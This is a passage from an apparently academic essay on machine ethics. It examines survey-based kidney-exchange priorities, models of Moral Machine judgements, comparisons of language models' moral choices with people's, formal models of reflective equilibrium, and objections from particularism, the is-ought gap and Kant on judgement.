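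Using the priorities at all made a large difference to some patients. Over 20 simulations of five years each, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without priorities. Every profile had about the same chance of a match without them, but when the program used them, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O may therefore lose a lot from the priorities, while one with an easily matched blood type loses little. The survey did not include a question about whether the priorities should affect hard-to-match patients most.

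### Which attributes people see

The survey didn't settle which attributes to include. Its open question captured only what came to mind, so people may have accepted attributes they didn't mention. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count. They stopped at three attributes because the next one, having dependants, got only 18 mentions. An exchange using these weights would therefore ignore a patient's children, even though most people who raised the subject wanted dependants considered and just 5 said they shouldn't count.

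The researchers also chose the levels of each attribute. Participants preferred the light drinker with cancer to the heavy drinker without it, which suggests that they cared more about behaviour than about general health. But the heavy drinker had five drinks a day, and the cancer was in remission. The preference might have reversed if the heavier drinker had only two drinks a day, or if the cancer were still growing.

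Leaving out an attribute doesn't remove its influence either. The survey left out race, which most participants considered an unacceptable basis for priority. Yet Awad and colleagues point out that ranking patients by general health could disadvantage poorer people, who are likely to have more illnesses besides kidney disease.

### Whether the effects add up

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute has a fixed effect, whatever the patient's other attributes. This version adds effects on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to multiplying the scores. Being 70 multiplies the score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer therefore gets 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038. (The published table appears to list these scores beside the wrong profiles, because they follow this pattern only in a different order.)

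The directly fitted scores don't quite follow the pattern. Heavy drinking alone gives 0.103 and cancer alone gives 0.236, so the pattern predicts 0.024 for both together, but the fitted score is 0.036. A second disadvantage seems to count for slightly less than it would alone. Both versions rank the eight profiles in the same order, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

It makes more difference in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements on whom a self-driving car should spare when it must hit someone. In Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, the simplest model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. Suppose the car must hit either a girl or an old woman. Adding another woman to both sides shouldn't affect the choice, because her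 value cancels out:

$$(u_{\text{girl}} + u_{\text{woman}}) - (u_{\text{old woman}} + u_{\text{woman}}) = u_{\text{girl}} - u_{\text{old woman}}.$$

When the girl's side was crossing illegally, people in the Moral Machine data were less inclined to spare it if an adult was with her, perhaps because they held the adult responsible. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new experiment, and three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant.

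They found the effect by training a neural network on 15 million judgements and looking for cases where a simpler model disagreed with it. They compared the simpler model with the network rather than with the raw data because its largest disagreements with the data were often noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99% of participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas.

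The model that only adds up the characters' weights predicted 71.9% of judgements. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%, and further rules and interactions brought it to 76.8%, the same as the network. So the interactions are real but add little to accuracy. Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. Predicting the most common answer to each dilemma was right only 80.4% of the time, even when tested on the data those answers came from.

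### Whether one set of weights fits everyone

A model can give each person their own weights, but the Moral Machine normally showed people only 13 dilemmas, which isn't enough to estimate many weights well. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with this by assuming that the members of a group have related weights. If $f_1$ lists the features of the outcome when the car swerves and $f_0$ lists those when it doesn't, person $i$ chooses to swerve with probability

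$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i \cdot (f_1 - f_0)}}, \qquad w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's list of weights, $w^g$ is the group's average and $\Sigma^g$ describes how people vary around it. This is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which estimates the individuals and the group together.

Suppose a simplified version of the model has only one weight, for saving the young. The group's average weight is 1, with a variance of 1, and Maria's answers alone suggest a weight of 3. If the estimate from her answers also has a variance of 1, the model puts her weight at 2. If more answers reduce that variance to 0.25, her estimated weight rises to 2.6. The full model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who strongly favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a few answers about babies help to predict answers about pregnancy.

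Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight answers from each person and tested it on the other five. It became more accurate as they added more people, up to 128, and outperformed simpler models that ignored either individual differences or the group. Its predictions were least certain for the dilemmas that people took longest to answer.

However, the modeller has to decide who belongs to Maria's group. If the group is her country, the model's estimate of her weights will stay fairly close to those of other people there until she has given enough answers to show that she differs. That is sensible for prediction, but Maria might object if someone claimed that the program represented her views after she had answered eight questions. Kim and colleagues also assumed that effects add up "for simplicity", and left open how to combine different people's weights into one decision.

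### How to combine people who disagree

Suppose three people repeatedly choose between a younger and an older patient. One picks the younger patient 95% of the time, while the other two pick the older patient 70% of the time. Which patient the model favors depends on how its builder combines their choices.

| Method | Patient chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Pool all the answers and follow the majority | Younger (51.7% of answers) |
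| Fit a weight to each person and average the weights | Younger |
| Let each person's model vote | Older (2 votes to 1) |
| Draw one person at random and follow their usual answer | Older with probability 2/3 |

The first two methods favour the person who answers most consistently. The person who gives the same answer 95% of the time gets a fitted weight of 2.94, while each of the others gets 0.85 in the opposite direction. The larger weight reflects only how rarely that person gives a different answer. A builder might mistake it for stronger moral conviction, but people can hesitate over questions they care about deeply.

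Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers in their survey. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) fits a distribution of weights to the same survey and draws a new set of weights from it whenever a pair joins the exchange, which is closer to drawing a person at random. Those weights, which don't represent the donor's own views, determine the value the program assigns to giving that pair's kidney to each possible recipient.

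Freedman measured success by the average rank of the recipients' profiles in the orderings that the drawn weights produce, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The median was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 without priorities. This is weak evidence for the new method, because the program chose plans using the same drawn weights that determined the ranks. A better argument for the method is that it sometimes gives priority to patients whom most people rank low. With the pooled scores, the exchange almost always matched patients with the top profile, while the new method spread the chances more evenly. The drawback is that two patients with the same profile may get different priority because the program happened to draw different weights.

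Freedman and colleagues also describe proposals to model each person separately and let the models vote. Such models could vote on cases that none of the people had seen, including a choice between more than two patients. But majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose one voter cares only about age and ranks three patients A, B, C, from youngest to oldest. Another cares only about how little they drink and ranks them B, C, A. A third cares only about health and ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Some voting rules would still produce a ranking in most such cases, but the builder has to choose which rule to use, and some are intractable to compute when there are many options.

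### People who change their answers or can't decide

The methods above assume that each person has a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people about the same kidney cases in several sessions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) says their work shows that people's moral preferences are unstable in contested cases. If a person gives their usual answer to a case 85% of the time, no model can be expected to predict their next answer more accurately than that. A survey that asks the question once also has a 15% chance of recording an answer the person doesn't usually give.

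Some people don't have a usual answer. McElfresh and colleagues let participants flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, and modelled several reasons for doing so. One is that the patients are too similar. A participant who flips a coin whenever the patients' scores differ by less than 1 would flip for scores of 6.0 and 6.5. Another is that both patients deserve the kidney, or that neither does. A participant who flips a coin only when both scores are above 8 would choose between 6.0 and 6.5 but flip for 8.5 and 10.

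Neither rule fits people who can't decide because the options are incommensurable, since the two options' scores needn't be close or high. A survey looking for such cases would have to include slightly improved versions of the patients' prospects, as in the small-improvement argument.

Without a coin-flip option, a survey also can't distinguish indecision from disagreement. If half the answers favour each patient, everyone may have been guessing, or half the participants may have been certain of one answer and half of the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives both patients the same score in either case. But tossing a coin seems a natural choice if nobody has a view, whereas two opposed groups may want a vote, a compromise or more discussion.

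### Modelling how people decide

People often use rules of thumb that a weighted sum can't represent. In interviews, some people said they considered only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. Others counted the attributes that favoured each patient. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore model a decision in two steps. The person first edits each attribute, for example by ignoring it or reducing it to "none" or "some". They then apply a fixed rule to the edited values. In the basic version, the probability of choosing patient $x$ over patient $y$ is

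$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the editing function for attribute $i$ and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If every $h_i$ is a straight line and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, this is ordinary logistic regression, in which each extra dependant has the same effect. The two-step model can instead learn a function that jumps between 0 and 1 dependants and then stays flat. In a more flexible version, one attribute can affect how the person edits another.

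Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependants and one for waiting more than six years. Patient A has one dependant and has waited seven years, while patient B has four dependants and has waited three. A wins by two points to one. B's three extra dependants make no difference, whereas a linear model that gave dependants any weight would count them.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of the 55 people in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, and to five simulated people they had programmed to use rules of thumb. The table gives the average share of choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

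| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The two-step model clearly outperforms the decision tree but performs about the same as logistic regression on real people. Its advantage on simulated people shows that it can recover thresholds where they exist, but not that real people use them. In the two-step model fitted to one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependants. This model predicted the participant's choices with an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression, a small difference given that each varied by about 0.04 or 0.05 between test runs.

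If two models predict equally well, we can't tell from their accuracy which one describes how people think, and their predictions may differ for cases that were rare in the data. Suppose nearly every pair in a survey contrasts a patient with no dependants and a patient with one. A threshold and a straight line will then predict almost the same answers, but their predictions can differ for a patient with one dependant and a patient with five. MedEthEx had the same problem, since two different principles fitted all four of its training cases. The obvious test is to ask people about the cases where the predictions differ. Until someone does this, choosing a model also means choosing whether to tell a patient who is refused a kidney "the other patient has more dependants" or "you have none", which are different reasons even if they usually favour the same person.

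The two-step model also assumes that the order in which people see the patients doesn't affect their choices, and that a person's choices between A and B and between B and C determine their choice between A and C. Cousins and colleagues know that people sometimes violate such conditions, and ask whether a program should follow the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. It seems better for a program that allocates kidneys to ignore order, since nobody would defend giving a patient priority for appearing first on the screen. The other irregularities may not all be mistakes.

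### Comparing language models with people

Large language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so their moral judgements might resemble people's even if no one surveys people. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models on kidney cases: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They reported the results in 2025 and revised them in a 2026 version of the paper. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

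The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect, or when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They disagreed more when the choice involved trade-offs. On the eight profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, people generally put age before drinking, while many models did the opposite. Some models also seemed to apply lexical priority. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas the scores fitted to people's answers imply that about 66% would choose a healthy 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer. In other contested cases, the models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more to time spent waiting.

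The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In 14 cases, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from eight of the models. A model's figure apparently counts departures from its own usual answer. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option, and they rarely chose "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" when the researchers offered one of those instead.

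Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing disagreement among many people with repeated answers from one model on the grounds that hospitals might consult the same model again and again, so its answers should reflect the range of human opinion. But a model could reflect that range in several ways. If 83% of people favour patient A, it could always recommend A and report that 17% disagree, or it could recommend B 17% of the time, much as Freedman's program draws weights at random. The first seems better for an adviser, because a doctor who sees only a recommendation of B wouldn't know that most people favour A.

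Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. Each person had judged 40 cases, of which 30 were used for training and 10 for testing.

| Predictor | Must choose a patient: before, after | May also flip a coin: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3%, 69.3% | 40.9%, 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9%, 73.6% | 45.9%, 59.4% |
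| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0%, 76.7% | 45.2%, 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1%, 72.1% | 41.4%, 56.4% |
| Decision tree trained only on these data | 77.6% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning helped considerably, but a simple decision tree did about as well as the best language model. The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but often not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. This may be partly because the prompts described the patients but not the person judging them. If two people disagree about the same case, a model that can't tell them apart will be wrong about at least one of them whenever it predicts the same answer for both.

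### What a majority can justify

Even if a survey measured everyone's judgements perfectly, a patient passed over for a kidney in favour of someone younger could still ask why other people's opinions should decide who gets it, and there are at least two answers.

One answer is that a majority is likely to be right. Freedman and colleagues note that their method fits a tradition of treating votes as evidence about an underlying truth. If 289 people judge independently, the majority is right about 96% of the time when each person has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 4% of the time when each has a 45% chance. We can't tell from the survey which percentage is closer to the truth, and people who share a prejudice don't judge independently. Agrawal and colleagues found that when the choice was between saving a person and saving a dog, participants were 11 to 28 percentage points less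 likely to save the person if that person was a criminal. A program that learned from these answers would reproduce that difference, whether or not it is defensible.

Freedman and colleagues try to reduce this problem by including only attributes that participants consider acceptable. This filter can exclude biases that people recognise and reject in themselves, such as racial bias, but not a prejudice that most participants endorse.

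The other answer is that people should have a say in a system that affects them, even if they may be wrong. This is a better defence of surveys, but it depends on asking the right people. Workers on Mechanical Turk aren't a representative sample of the public, let alone of kidney patients and donors. Freedman and colleagues accept this and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would involve patients, donors, doctors and policymakers, but they don't know the best mix. Medical training, for example, doesn't seem to help anyone judge how much a patient's children should count.

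Medical knowledge would still help participants get the facts right. Some may have ranked patients with skin cancer lower because they overestimated how likely it was to return. In the fitted score, that mistake looks the same as a value. A survey could reduce the problem by telling participants how long each patient was likely to live with a new kidney. Their answers would then show more clearly whether they favoured youth itself or the years of life that usually come with it.

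## Justifying the choices, and the case against codifying morality

A builder may have to defend the model's scale, trade-off rule and weights to someone they disadvantage. The builder can't justify a choice by citing a moral theory that doesn't address it, or by citing a survey if the public may be wrong. The usual defence draws on both theory and surveys, using the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971. You start with the judgements you already hold, look for principles that would account for them, and revise one or the other wherever they conflict, until the two agree and so support each other.

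### Testing principles against measured intuitions

Awad and colleagues turn this method into a research programme that tests moral principles, written as logic, formulas or code, against intuitions about particular acts, measured in representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers run the principles on toy examples, edge cases, simulations or real decisions, and compare the results with the intuitions using measures such as accuracy and bias. When the two conflict, they change the principle or give up the intuition, and then test again.

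For example, if builders found that giving priority to kidney patients in good general health disadvantaged poorer patients, they would amend the rule and test it again. Sometimes the intuitions should change instead. Most people don't know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, and telling them might bring their judgements closer to those of experts.

In both examples a missing fact shows which side to revise. The choice is harder when the German rule against considering victims' ages conflicts with the public's wish to spare the young, because neither side seems to have overlooked anything. The rule scores worse than public opinion if researchers measure how often a principle matches public opinion, but better if they measure whether it treats age groups alike. Awad and colleagues leave such conflicts to collective reflection, so their method doesn't settle which measure to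 use.

### A formula for equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, wrote the method as a formula, partly to answer critics who doubted that it had any definite content. They represent a topic as a fixed list of $N$ sentences and their negations, along with the logical relations between them. An agent has a set of commitments $C$, which are the sentences the agent accepts, and a theory $T$, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The agent's starting commitments are $C_0$. The value of the agent's position is

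$$Z = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0),$$

where the three weights add up to 1 and the other terms are

- *account* ($A$), which is highest if the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else;
- *systematicity* ($S$), which is highest if a single principle makes up the whole theory, and otherwise improves as the principles become fewer and imply more;
- *faithfulness* ($F$), which is highest if the agent still holds all the starting commitments.

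Each term equals $1 - x^2$, where $x$ measures how far the position falls short. For account, $x$ is the total penalty divided by $N$, with a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted. For faithfulness, $x$ is the number of starting commitments that the agent has denied or dropped, divided by $N$. For systematicity, $x$ is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences they imply.

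The agent first picks the theory that maximizes $Z$ with the commitments held fixed, then picks the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. It can stop at a position with less than the highest possible $Z$, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended at a position with the highest possible $Z$, and in 75% of those the theory implied every commitment and nothing else.

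These runs used a list of only seven sentences. The agent can accept, deny or leave open each one, which allows $3^7$, or 2,187, sets of commitments. With 50 sentences there would be about $7 \times 10^{23}$, so this method of justification, like exact moral calculation, becomes intractable. Beisbart and colleagues suggest letting the agent change one commitment at a time.

One of their examples shows the effect of the weights. An agent starts with five commitments. A single principle implies four of them and has no bearing on the fifth. For instance, the principle might be about harm to the living, and the fifth commitment might be that we should keep promises to the dead. The agent can deal with the fifth commitment in three ways.

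| What the agent does with the fifth commitment | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | $Z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives it up | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Makes it a second principle | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.989 |
| Keeps it without explaining it | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |

Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, and report that the agent gives up its commitment about promises to the dead. The other two rows follow from their formulas. Each option lowers one of the three terms by 1/49, so the best option is the one that lowers the term with the smallest weight. If systematicity had the smallest weight, the agent would adopt a second principle, as Ross might. If account had the smallest weight, the agent would keep the commitment without being able to explain it.

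Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that it only reshuffles a person's prejudices. Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative it is depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. That is a fair answer to Brandt, but it also means that "I reached this view by reflective equilibrium" is an incomplete justification unless the speaker also states the weights used.

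The squares in the formula are a further choice. They penalize two unexplained commitments four times as heavily as one, so an agent can tolerate one with a small penalty but not several. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, also tested versions without the squares, where a second unexplained commitment only doubles the penalty.

### Do the weights need weights?

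A builder who uses reflective equilibrium to justify the weight on autonomy therefore needs three more weights. If the builder must justify those with a second reflective equilibrium, that will need weights too, and so on without end.

Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to set the weights, without choosing among them. One is to look for the values that make the model behave as supporters of reflective equilibrium expect. But this also fits a theory to judgements, so someone has to decide how good the fit must be and how far to trust those expectations. Another is to let the weights vary with the topic, which requires a rule connecting topics to weights. A third is to let each agent choose the weights. That ends the regress of choices, but Beisbart and colleagues admit that the method may then seem quite arbitrary.

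The regress is less of a problem if the exact weights don't affect the result. In the promises example, the agent gives up the fifth commitment under every set of weights in which faithfulness counts least. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights lead to the same best positions, so does every mixture of the two. A builder can therefore test a few extreme settings and, if they all lead to the same best positions, needs to defend only a range of weights. If the results differ, as they would for a utilitarian willing to drop many intuitions and a deontologist who isn't, the builder has to choose between them.

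*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) discusses a similar regress about the judgements that go into reflective equilibrium. Peter Singer and others object that these judgements often come from prejudice or religious upbringing. Beisbart and Brun answer that the agent should also have a background theory about when intuitions are reliable. That theory needs justifying too, and they find it attractive to justify the theory and the judgements together, by reflective equilibrium. One could treat the weights in the same way. This looks circular, though less so if, as they propose, some judgements have a degree of credibility independent of the process. It seems a reasonable way for one person to put their views in order, but it gives somebody who started with different views little reason to accept the result.

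### Whose equilibrium

Simulations suggest that people who start with different views usually end up with different ones. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a large simulation study by Andreas Freivogel that used the same model. A single agent fairly often reached a unique result, but agents with different starting commitments seldom reached the same one. They did move closer together, and their final positions contradicted each other much less often than their initial ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and also found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. In their later work, agents who heard more about one another's judgements were more likely to agree on a principle.

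Freivogel doesn't think this counts against the method, since several positions may be equally justified. But a hospital can run only one allocation program at a time, so it needs some way to choose among the equilibria.

*Doing Ethics with AI*, by Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues, proposes a procedure for this. Researchers collect candidate policies from the public, experts and ethical theories. A program then scores how far pairs of candidates from different sources converge and recommends the policy with the highest total score. One of the coauthors is Singer, who criticized reflective equilibrium in 1974.

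If the total is a simple sum, the result depends on how many similar candidates people submit. Suppose public policy P scores 90 with one expert's proposal and 30 with another's, while Q scores 30 and 80. P wins by 120 to 110. If a third expert submits a reworded copy of the second proposal, Q wins by 190 to 150, although nobody has offered a new reason. The five steps that Ghose and colleagues list also only rank the candidates. None of them revises a policy in response to a conflict, and such revision was the main idea of reflective equilibrium.

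### Features that change sides

Some philosophers think no amount of adjustment will produce a correct set of principles. Jonathan Dancy is the best-known of these particularists. Against a model with fixed weights, his argument is:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another.
2. A fixed weight makes a feature count in the same direction in every case.
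3. So no set of fixed weights gives every feature its correct importance.

In one of Dancy's examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to give it back to him. Then you learn that he stole it from a library. Dancy thinks you now have no reason at all to return it to him, not even one that the library's claim outweighs.

A modeller can accept all this and add an *interaction term*, a number that applies only when two features occur together. Let $b$ be 1 if you borrowed the book from the friend and $s$ be 1 if he stole it, with both 0 otherwise. If the case for returning it to him is $2b - 2bs$, it is 2 for an ordinary loan and 0 for the stolen book. The importance of borrowing then depends on whether the book was stolen, although the numbers in the formula are fixed. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally that reasons can depend on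 context and still follow principles, as long as the principles describe the dependence.

Interaction terms become unmanageable if every combination of features might matter. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,023 combinations, each of which could need its own number. A model that includes them all is only a restatement of the verdicts, like a ranking that builds the whole context into each option.

Default rules need fewer numbers. A program could have the rule "return what you borrow to the person who lent it" and another that switches this rule off for stolen goods. It would conclude that you should return a borrowed book, then withdraw that conclusion when given the information that the book was stolen. John Horty, who developed a logic of this kind, argues that it allows for the changes Dancy describes while deriving verdicts from principles. Dancy accepts that some features count for or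 against an action by default.

John McDowell has a stronger objection, which concerns rules of every kind. He argued in 1979 that however carefully people write down what virtue requires, cases will turn up in which applying the code mechanically would be wrong:

1. Any code has a finite number of rules, which somebody wrote with certain cases in mind.
2. For any such code, there will be further cases in which a good person can see that following it would be wrong.
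3. So a good person's knowledge of how to act isn't knowledge of a code.

Perhaps your friend stole the book because the library was about to burn it. The program then needs an exception to its exception. McDowell claims that such cases will always turn up. This is hard to prove, since a finite code that nobody has thought of yet might cover every case, but failed attempts to write such a code are some evidence for his claim.

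In 2006, Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how someone could learn to judge cases without principles. He trained a small network on descriptions of killing and allowing to die, labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any moral rules. He concluded that a network trained this way could classify some new cases. But people also reclassify cases when they notice that two of their verdicts are inconsistent, and he thought principles best explained how they do that.

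Guarini's first finding supports the particularists' view of learning, and his second supports reflective equilibrium, which depends on people revising their verdicts. His network also helps clarify what "codify" can mean, because a trained network is a finite program that returns a verdict on any case one can describe to it. If one were always right, a computer could get morality right even though nobody could state the principles it followed. McDowell's argument doesn't clearly rule that out. But we would need people who already judged well to check the network's verdicts on new cases, so it wouldn't replace their judgement.

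On all these replies, the importance of a feature still depends on what accompanies it, and none of them guarantees that the modeller's list of features or exceptions is complete. That may be tolerable for a narrow task. A kidney exchange can list most of what matters about a match, and its staff can step in when something unexpected turns up. The lack of a guarantee is much less likely to be tolerable in a program that advises people about their whole lives.

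Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, are more confident about rules. They argue that anyone who concludes that Jane is wrong to lie to Mary relies on a rule such as "it is wrong to lie to someone gratuitously" and on the fact that Jane's lie is gratuitous. But "gratuitously" means roughly "without a good reason". The rule doesn't need to list exceptions because that word covers them all, so a program would still need to know which reasons for lying are good.

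### From what people think to what is right

Kim and colleagues have their own objection to many models, especially those that learn values from data:

1. A record of how people behave or judge contains only facts about those people.
2. No valid argument leads from such facts alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. So the record alone can't establish what a machine ought to do.

The extra premise "machines ought to have our values" would close the gap. Kim and colleagues accept this, but ask what justifies the premise. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and because it learned from them successfully, it replied in kind.

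Choosing better people for a model to learn from is hard. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often act on prejudices they would reject if they noticed them, and they share Hooker and Kim's doubts about ethicists' intuitions. Anyone who removes biased judgements from the data needs a standard for bias, and the argument would be circular if that standard came from the same data.

In their alternative, ethical principles supply all the moral standards, and the program learns only facts. It derives a *test proposition* from a principle and an action plan, and checks it against what it has learned about the world. For a plan to borrow money on a false promise, the test proposition might be that lenders would still believe such promises if everyone with the same reasons made them. Data about lenders can show whether that is true, but not whether the principle behind the test is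 correct. Kim and colleagues call their principles "independently justified" but don't defend them in the paper. If moral philosophers defend them by reflective equilibrium, the approach again depends on people's judgements.

That needn't break the ban on deriving "ought" from "is". "Lying is wrong" is a moral premise, while "90% of people think lying is wrong" is a fact about people. Someone who uses their own judgements in reflective equilibrium reasons from moral premises. Awad and colleagues start from measured intuitions, which are facts about people, so their method needs a reason to move from those facts to moral premises. The available reasons are the two discussed above for surveys, that the public's judgements are good evidence of what is right or that people are entitled to a say in what affects them. Both are normative claims, so a builder who states one of them has answered the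 logical objection but still has to defend the claim.

The dispute became heated over Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations and let the public ask it about anything. Its answers could be quite sensitive to context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, doing so to save your child as acceptable, and doing so to please your child as wrong. It also reproduced people's inconsistencies. Herzog (2021), in *Can a moral machine make good decisions about animals?*, reports that Delphi's answers gave animals the same rights as humans but then classified killing and eating cows as acceptable. Reproducing that inconsistency is a success if the aim is to predict what people say, but not if it is to find out how to treat cows.

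In *A word on machine ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make a general criticism of programs that compute moral verdicts from text, using Delphi as their main example. They object to treating recorded judgements as a source of norms, and would rather machine ethics focused on present and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's judgements, and that nobody should take moral advice from it. They defended learning from judgements by citing Rawls, who in 1951 proposed starting the search for moral principles with the considered judgements of competent people. Their revised account, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. They report that Delphi handled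 new situations better than off-the-shelf language models of the time, but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They also tested a hybrid version that combines learned judgements with explicit moral principles, which they presented as closer to what Rawls had in mind.

This is a good reply about Delphi's purpose, but it fits less well with Delphi's answers, which took the form "it's wrong" and not "most of the people we asked would call it wrong". The answers could easily be reworded, but the difficulty returns when somebody builds Delphi into another program, for example to block replies that it predicts people would condemn, one kind of use the 2025 paper explores. The program then acts on the prediction as if it were a norm, so whoever installs it needs the extra premise even if Jiang and colleagues don't. Adding explicit principles removes that need only if they can override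 the predictions and have a justification of their own.

### Whether a gap is a defect

Throughout this field, modellers find that a theory doesn't settle something their program needs. They tend to regard this as a discovery about the theory. Kant would have disagreed, at least about some of these gaps. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he argued that applying rules takes a power of judgement that no rule can supply, and that a doctor or judge may know all the rules and still apply them badly. Extended to formal ethics, his argument is:

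1. To apply a rule, someone has to judge whether the case falls under it.
2. If a further rule guided that judgement, someone would have to judge how to apply the further rule.
3. So at some point people must apply a rule without another rule to guide them.
4. A theory isn't defective for leaving out what no theory could contain.
5. So a modeller who fills such a gap is adding to the theory, not completing it.

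Ross took a similar view of conflicts between duties. He wrote, borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, that the decision rests with perception. In *Moral Artifacts*, a student thesis, Jun Kyung You complains that AI researchers expect ethics to provide a ready-made formal specification, as if the great moral philosophers had all been trying to write one.

Modellers can answer that a theory which gives no verdict on a case hasn't been fully stated, and that "use your judgement" can hide a lot of arbitrariness. Awad and colleagues give the example of hospitals short of beds or ventilators in a pandemic. Even the most detailed official policies can leave room for discretion. Doctors may then follow principles they aren't aware of, which can vary from doctor to doctor and even contradict each other. Whether a patient gets a ventilator could depend on which doctor is on shift, and that is a problem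 even if no rule could replace judgement completely. Writing the policy as a program would at least force someone to say how the hospital ranks patients.

This reply works well against leaving the ranking to judgement, but it doesn't answer Kant's point about application. Before a program can rank patients by their chance of survival and their other illnesses, someone must first judge whether a patient's asthma is serious enough to record. MedEthEx needed an ethicist to decide whether a patient's refusal was fully autonomous before it could run. In such cases formalisation moves judgement from the verdict to the description of the case. That can still be an improvement, because two doctors may agree more easily on how serious a patient's asthma is than on who should live.

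Whether a gap counts against a theory also depends on what its proponents claim it can do. Kant said that every duty follows from one requirement, so if his formula can't tell us which circumstances belong in a maxim, that is a problem for him even if he was right about judgement, because deciding which maxim to test partly determines what the rule forbids, whereas judging whether an act is a lie only applies a rule. Ross never promised a way to resolve all conflicts between duties, so W.D.'s need for weights is no criticism of him. Utilitarians who say that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest well-being must say whether they mean total or average well-being. If two options are incommensurable, a theory that does not rank them may still be complete and correct.

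A modeller can check whether a result comes from the theory by writing a second formalisation that keeps everything the theory's author said but makes the open choices differently. If both versions produce the same result, it probably comes from the theory. If the results differ, at least one depends on the modeller's additions. Singh's inconsistency result would need this check, because it partly depends on her choice of logic.

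### Formalising only what people agree on

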